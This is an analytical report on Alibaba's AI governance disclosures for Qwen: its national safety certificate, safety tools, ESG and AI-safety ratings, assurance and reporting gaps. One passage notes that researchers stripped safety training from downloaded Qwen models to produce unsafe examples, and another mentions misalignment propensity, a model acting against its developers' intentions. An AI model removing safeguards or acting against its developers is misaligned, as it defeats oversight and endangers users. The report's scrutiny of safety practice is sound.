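In the 2026 report, Alibaba says Qwen has an enhanced-level certificate under GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard covers a service's training data, model and safety measures. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory.

Alibaba's *Business integrity* web page describes Qwen models as "among the first" to reach this level. In both places, the company omits the name of the body that granted the certificate, the Qwen models it covers, the test results, and what the enhanced level requires. The certificate is evidence that an assessor found Qwen compliant with Chinese requirements, but readers can't tell how demanding the assessment was.

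Alibaba also lists GB/T 45654-2025 among the standards it helped to write, so it had a say in the requirements it later met. Companies often take part in writing standards, and Alibaba's involvement is no reason to distrust the assessor.

### Which measures apply to Qwen

In the four pages on technology ethics in its 2026 report, Alibaba mentions Qwen by name only in connection with the certificate and in the name QwenGuard. Alibaba is more direct on its web page *Model Governance*, where it forbids people to use Qwen to cause harm in a section on prohibited uses. The table shows how closely Alibaba ties each measure to the models.

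| Measure | Link to Qwen |
|---|---|
| National certificate, prohibited uses | Alibaba names Qwen |
| Five training steps, filters, notices, monitoring, content labels | Described for Alibaba's models and applications in general, which should include Qwen |
| Ethics dataset | Gradually entering training, but Alibaba names no model |
| S-Eval | Its developers tested early Qwen models; no current use on Qwen stated |
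| Qwen3Guard | The Qwen team used it to train a version of Qwen3-4B |
| YuFeng-XGuard, native guardrail, PlugGuard, QwenGuard | Use in Qwen services not stated |
| Constructive safety alignment | Use in Qwen not stated |

Alibaba may well use some of the tools in the last two rows, but a reader of the ESG report should not assume that a Qwen chatbot has them.

The Qwen team's own publications confirm part of the account. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that the team builds filters for questions and answers and knows how to train a model for safety. Before this safety training, Qwen3-4B gave safe answers in only 47.5% of cases, as graded by a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the test consisted mostly of harmful prompts from a collection of attacks, so the figure does not apply to larger Qwen models or to ordinary use.

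Alibaba's page *Building digital platforms for enterprise customers* promotes the coding and reasoning abilities of two newer models, Qwen3.6-Plus (released in March 2026) and Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026), but gives no safety results for either.

Downloaded models are the largest gap in the 2026 system because Alibaba's filters and monitoring do not reach them. Alibaba's own researchers have shown that a downloaded model's safety training can also be removed. Yuan and colleagues removed it from Qwen-14B-Chat to build S-Eval, and *YuFeng-XGuard* used open models without their safety training, including Qwen models, to produce unsafe examples.

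## How outside observers judged the disclosures

ESG raters, AI safety researchers, digital-rights groups and investors have all assessed Alibaba. The assessments discussed here cover the whole company, its technical papers or its models, and none grades the technology ethics chapter separately. Alibaba does reasonably well on general ESG ratings and badly on AI safety.

### ESG ratings

These are the ratings on Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* page:

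| Rater | Scale | Alibaba's result |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | CCC to AAA (best) | BBB |
| Sustainalytics | 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 16.0, "low risk" |
| Hang Seng Indexes and HKQAA | D to AAA (best) | A- |
| CDP | F to A (best) | B |

The page has no dates for the ratings, but the MSCI and CDP grades also appear in the June 2026 report. MSCI's BBB is the middle grade of seven.

AI can account for only a small part of these results. CDP's grade covers only climate change, and the other three raters each combine many subjects, such as carbon, staff and board oversight, into one result. For comparison, technology ethics is one of 21 issues on Alibaba's own list of material topics. The raters use their own lists and weights, so AI's share may be larger or smaller, but a company could do badly on AI and still get a good overall score.

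ESG raters assess Alibaba's wider disclosures and conduct. The ESG report is probably an important source for them, since Alibaba chooses its topics partly based on the raters' criteria. But Alibaba publishes only its total scores, so readers can learn almost nothing from its "low risk" score about whether Qwen is safe.

### The AI Safety Index

The harshest assessment came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* gave Alibaba Cloud a D-, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and ranked it sixth of nine companies.

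The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public sources, such as research papers and benchmark results, and from a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Alibaba did not respond to the survey, and neither did xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

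The table compares Alibaba with the two other Chinese developers in the index and with Anthropic, which had the highest overall score.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
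| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

The index is based mostly on Alibaba's wider disclosures, but the "current harms" grade also depends on how the models behave. That grade draws on several safety benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety and TrustLLM, as well as on privacy, watermarking and military use. Alibaba did best in this area. The institute calls Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger-than-expected" and says the company disclosed more than its peers about misalignment propensity, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Alibaba does not discuss that tendency in its 2026 technology ethics chapter, so the ESG report leaves out some of the company's better safety disclosures.

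The experts probably did not see the 2026 ESG report, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and Alibaba published the report that same month. The two-page chapter from 2025 was available to them. The new report has some evidence that could help Alibaba in the next edition. For example, Alibaba presents its global AI security challenge as part of its bug bounty programme, and the institute counts bug bounties under risk assessment.

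The institute recommends that Alibaba do more safety research of its own, set up a whistleblower policy and publish a full safety framework, which is a document explaining how a developer will identify and respond to severe risks. The recommendations for Z.ai and DeepSeek are worded identically, so they are better read as a criticism of Chinese developers in general than as a close study of Alibaba.

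The institute's claim that Alibaba has no clear whistleblowing channel is too sweeping. In its 2026 report, Alibaba describes more than 150 channels for reporting misconduct, and it accepts anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. However, these channels mainly concern corruption, and Alibaba doesn't explain whether an engineer could use them to report an unsafe model. The institute would still have good reason to ask for a policy that covers AI.

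Alibaba scored slightly higher (0.98) in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from December 2025, but came last of eight companies. It has since moved up the ranking because xAI and DeepSeek lost more points and a newcomer, Mistral, came last. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the small fall in Alibaba's score doesn't necessarily mean its practices got worse. On military use, the institute notes US allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud denies.

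### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose, not on how safe their models are. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford assessed Alibaba for the first time that year, and the company scored in the bottom half, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

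According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and Stanford's researchers had to prepare the reports for the other six. Those six included Alibaba and Anthropic, so not submitting a report was not unique to Chinese companies.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* assesses Qwen 3. The first 16 indicators concern training data, and Alibaba earned a point on three of them. Two points were for explaining which models it used to generate synthetic data and why. The third was for disclosing the size of the training data, about 36 trillion tokens.

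The other 13 indicators help assess Alibaba's stated preference for training texts with clear ownership and lawful origins. Stanford's researchers looked for the sources and found that Alibaba did not name its main public datasets, its web crawler or the companies that license data to it. They found news of an apparent licensing deal with China Media Group, but no mention of it in Alibaba's own documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Alibaba chooses its sources carefully, though it may well do so.

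The scoring is strict, and a partial disclosure can score zero. Alibaba states in its Qwen Chat privacy policy that it may use de-identified user content to improve its AI models. Although this is useful to Qwen Chat users, it earned no points because Alibaba does not disclose whether its other products also supply data.

For these 16 indicators, the researchers cite Qwen 3's technical report, the Qwen Chat privacy policy and a news story, but never the ESG report. Using it would probably not have raised the score, because the 2025 chapter's short description of data selection and cleaning is much less specific than the index requires. The Qwen team gives more detail in the technical report, where it describes, for instance, labelling over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety.

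### Disclosure to regulators instead of the public

These indexes arguably understate the work of Chinese developers. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company may have explained its safety measures to a regulator without publishing them. Developers can also show their work by helping to write standards and getting certified under them. Alibaba has done both. Besides the standard under which Qwen is certified, it lists national standards on labelling AI content and digital watermarks among those it led or helped to write.

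The Future of Life Institute's choice of indicators gives some support to this argument. Its section on voluntary commitments covers the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the institute's own survey and a public statement on superintelligence. The section has no indicator for the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which Alibaba signed.

The institute took Chinese regulation into account when it gave Alibaba a low grade. It writes that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not independent leadership on safety. One of the seven experts on the panel, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

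Disclosure to a regulator also does little to inform readers of an ESG report, because investors and foreign customers generally can't read a security assessment filed with a Chinese agency. The filing may make Qwen safer, but it doesn't help them judge how safe it is. Alibaba could publish a summary of the results without revealing how to bypass its filters.

### Digital-rights groups and investors

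The digital-rights assessments are older. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alibaba Group* page brings together several of them:

| Assessment | Companies assessed | Alibaba's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking Digital Rights, 2020 | 26 | 25 out of 100 |
| Digital Inclusion Benchmark, 2020 | 100 | 31 out of 100 |
| Digital Inclusion Benchmark, 2021 | 150 | 16 out of 100 |
| Digital Inclusion Benchmark, 2023 | 200 | 41 out of 100 |
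| Global Child Forum, 2023 | 795 | 3.8 out of 10 |

Ranking Digital Rights examined policies and practices that affect free expression and privacy. The World Benchmarking Alliance's Digital Inclusion Benchmark covered access to technology, digital skills, trustworthy use, and open and ethical innovation. AI ethics falls mainly under the last of these, so it made up only part of the score.

These assessments all came before the 2024 ESG report and concern Alibaba's wider disclosures or its effects on people, so they are poor evidence about the company's current AI governance.

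The Centre also asks companies to respond to allegations of human rights abuse. Alibaba has answered 20% of these requests. Together with the unanswered safety survey, this suggests that the company often doesn't reply to outside critics, though it may have answered some privately.

Alibaba has been more responsive to at least one investor. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, has discussed corporate governance with the company since 2015 and ESG reporting since 2017. In its feedback on an ESG report from 2019, it asked for more on ESG governance, cybersecurity and carbon emissions. At the end of 2021, Alibaba confirmed that it would publish an ESG report every year from 2022. It had also made its board more independent, as Federated Hermes had asked.

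One of the remaining requests from the investor Federated Hermes was for more information on digital rights, "including the ethical use of artificial intelligence". Its account is undated but appears to come from around 2022, before Alibaba published most of its material on AI governance. Alibaba has since disclosed much of what an investor might have wanted to know about its policies and committees. It is unclear whether the request influenced these disclosures, because Alibaba had other reasons to write about AI by then.

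### What the accountants checked

Companies often pay an outside firm to check parts of their ESG reports, a service called assurance. For the 2025 report, Alibaba hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young Hua Ming, which signed its assurance statement on June 11, 2025.

The assurance firm checked selected policies, programmes and figures on employment, health and safety, training, suppliers, product responsibility, corruption and community investment, but not on technology ethics. Its product responsibility checks covered Alibaba's privacy policies and complaints about its cloud business, and left out the ethics committee, the ethics reviews and the safety measures for AI models. The firm said it had done no assurance work on the rest of the report and had reached no conclusion about it.

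Even for the subjects it covered, Ernst & Young gave only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit. The firm interviewed employees, confirmed that policies existed and tested samples of the data, but did not test whether Alibaba's internal controls worked. If it had applied the same limited checks to technology ethics, it could have confirmed that Alibaba had rules for ethics reviews, but not that the reviews were done well.

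The 2026 report also has a data verification statement in its appendix. A check of the figures would cover little about technology ethics, because the table of key figures has no entry for it. In the governance chapter, Alibaba writes that it regularly publishes third-party-audited financial reports and ESG reports. The Chinese sentence can mean that both kinds of report are audited, which would overstate what Ernst & Young did in 2025.

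Outside bodies have separately checked some of Alibaba's AI work, through the ISO 42001 certificates and Qwen's national safety certificate, but these certificates don't verify the chapter's other claims.

### What the chapters leave out

The 2025 and 2026 technology ethics chapters have five important gaps:

- the number of ethics reviews
- how many projects the reviewers changed or refused
- AI incidents, such as a model causing harm after release
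- safety results for each model
- thresholds for severe risks

Alibaba does publish comparable figures on other subjects. These are from the chapters just before technology ethics in the 2026 report:

| Subject | Figures for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Corruption | 488 potential risks found, 446 of them dealt with; 37 employee cases sent to the judicial authorities |
| Suppliers | 48 blacklisted for bribing employees |
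| Privacy | 11 special compliance audits; no major data leaks |
| Cybersecurity | 9 emergency drills |

These figures show that Alibaba can count its checks and is willing to publish some unflattering results. It does so partly because Hong Kong's stock exchange asks companies for the number of concluded corruption cases.

The numbers in the technology ethics chapter mostly describe tools and publicity. Alibaba reports, for example, that its public education series on AI had included 60 livestreams and drawn more than a million views by March 2026. The number of AI projects that went through an ethics review would be more useful, though it would need context, because a thousand quick approvals could mean less than ten careful reviews. The best evidence that the process makes a difference would be the number of projects that reviewers changed or refused.

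The missing incident figures are also hard to interpret. Alibaba may have had no serious AI incidents in fiscal 2026, but it doesn't say so, though it does for data leaks. It describes a company-wide system for grading and handling emergencies and reports more than 2,800 drills that year. The scenarios it names are data security, cybersecurity, personnel safety and fire. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include harmful chatbot answers or dangerous open-source releases.

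The lack of safety results for each model would be the easiest gap to fill. A table of S-Eval scores for the main models released each year would let readers see whether the models are getting safer.

Setting thresholds for severe risks would take more work. A developer might decide in advance how much help a model could give with making a biological weapon before the company would refuse to release it. Deciding before release matters especially for open weights, which Alibaba can't recall. Publishing thresholds doesn't guarantee that a company will keep them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to such limits. Because those pledges were public, outsiders could see the changes.

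Alibaba grades business risks by likelihood and impact and reports major ones to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, but it has not published criteria for what counts as a major AI risk.
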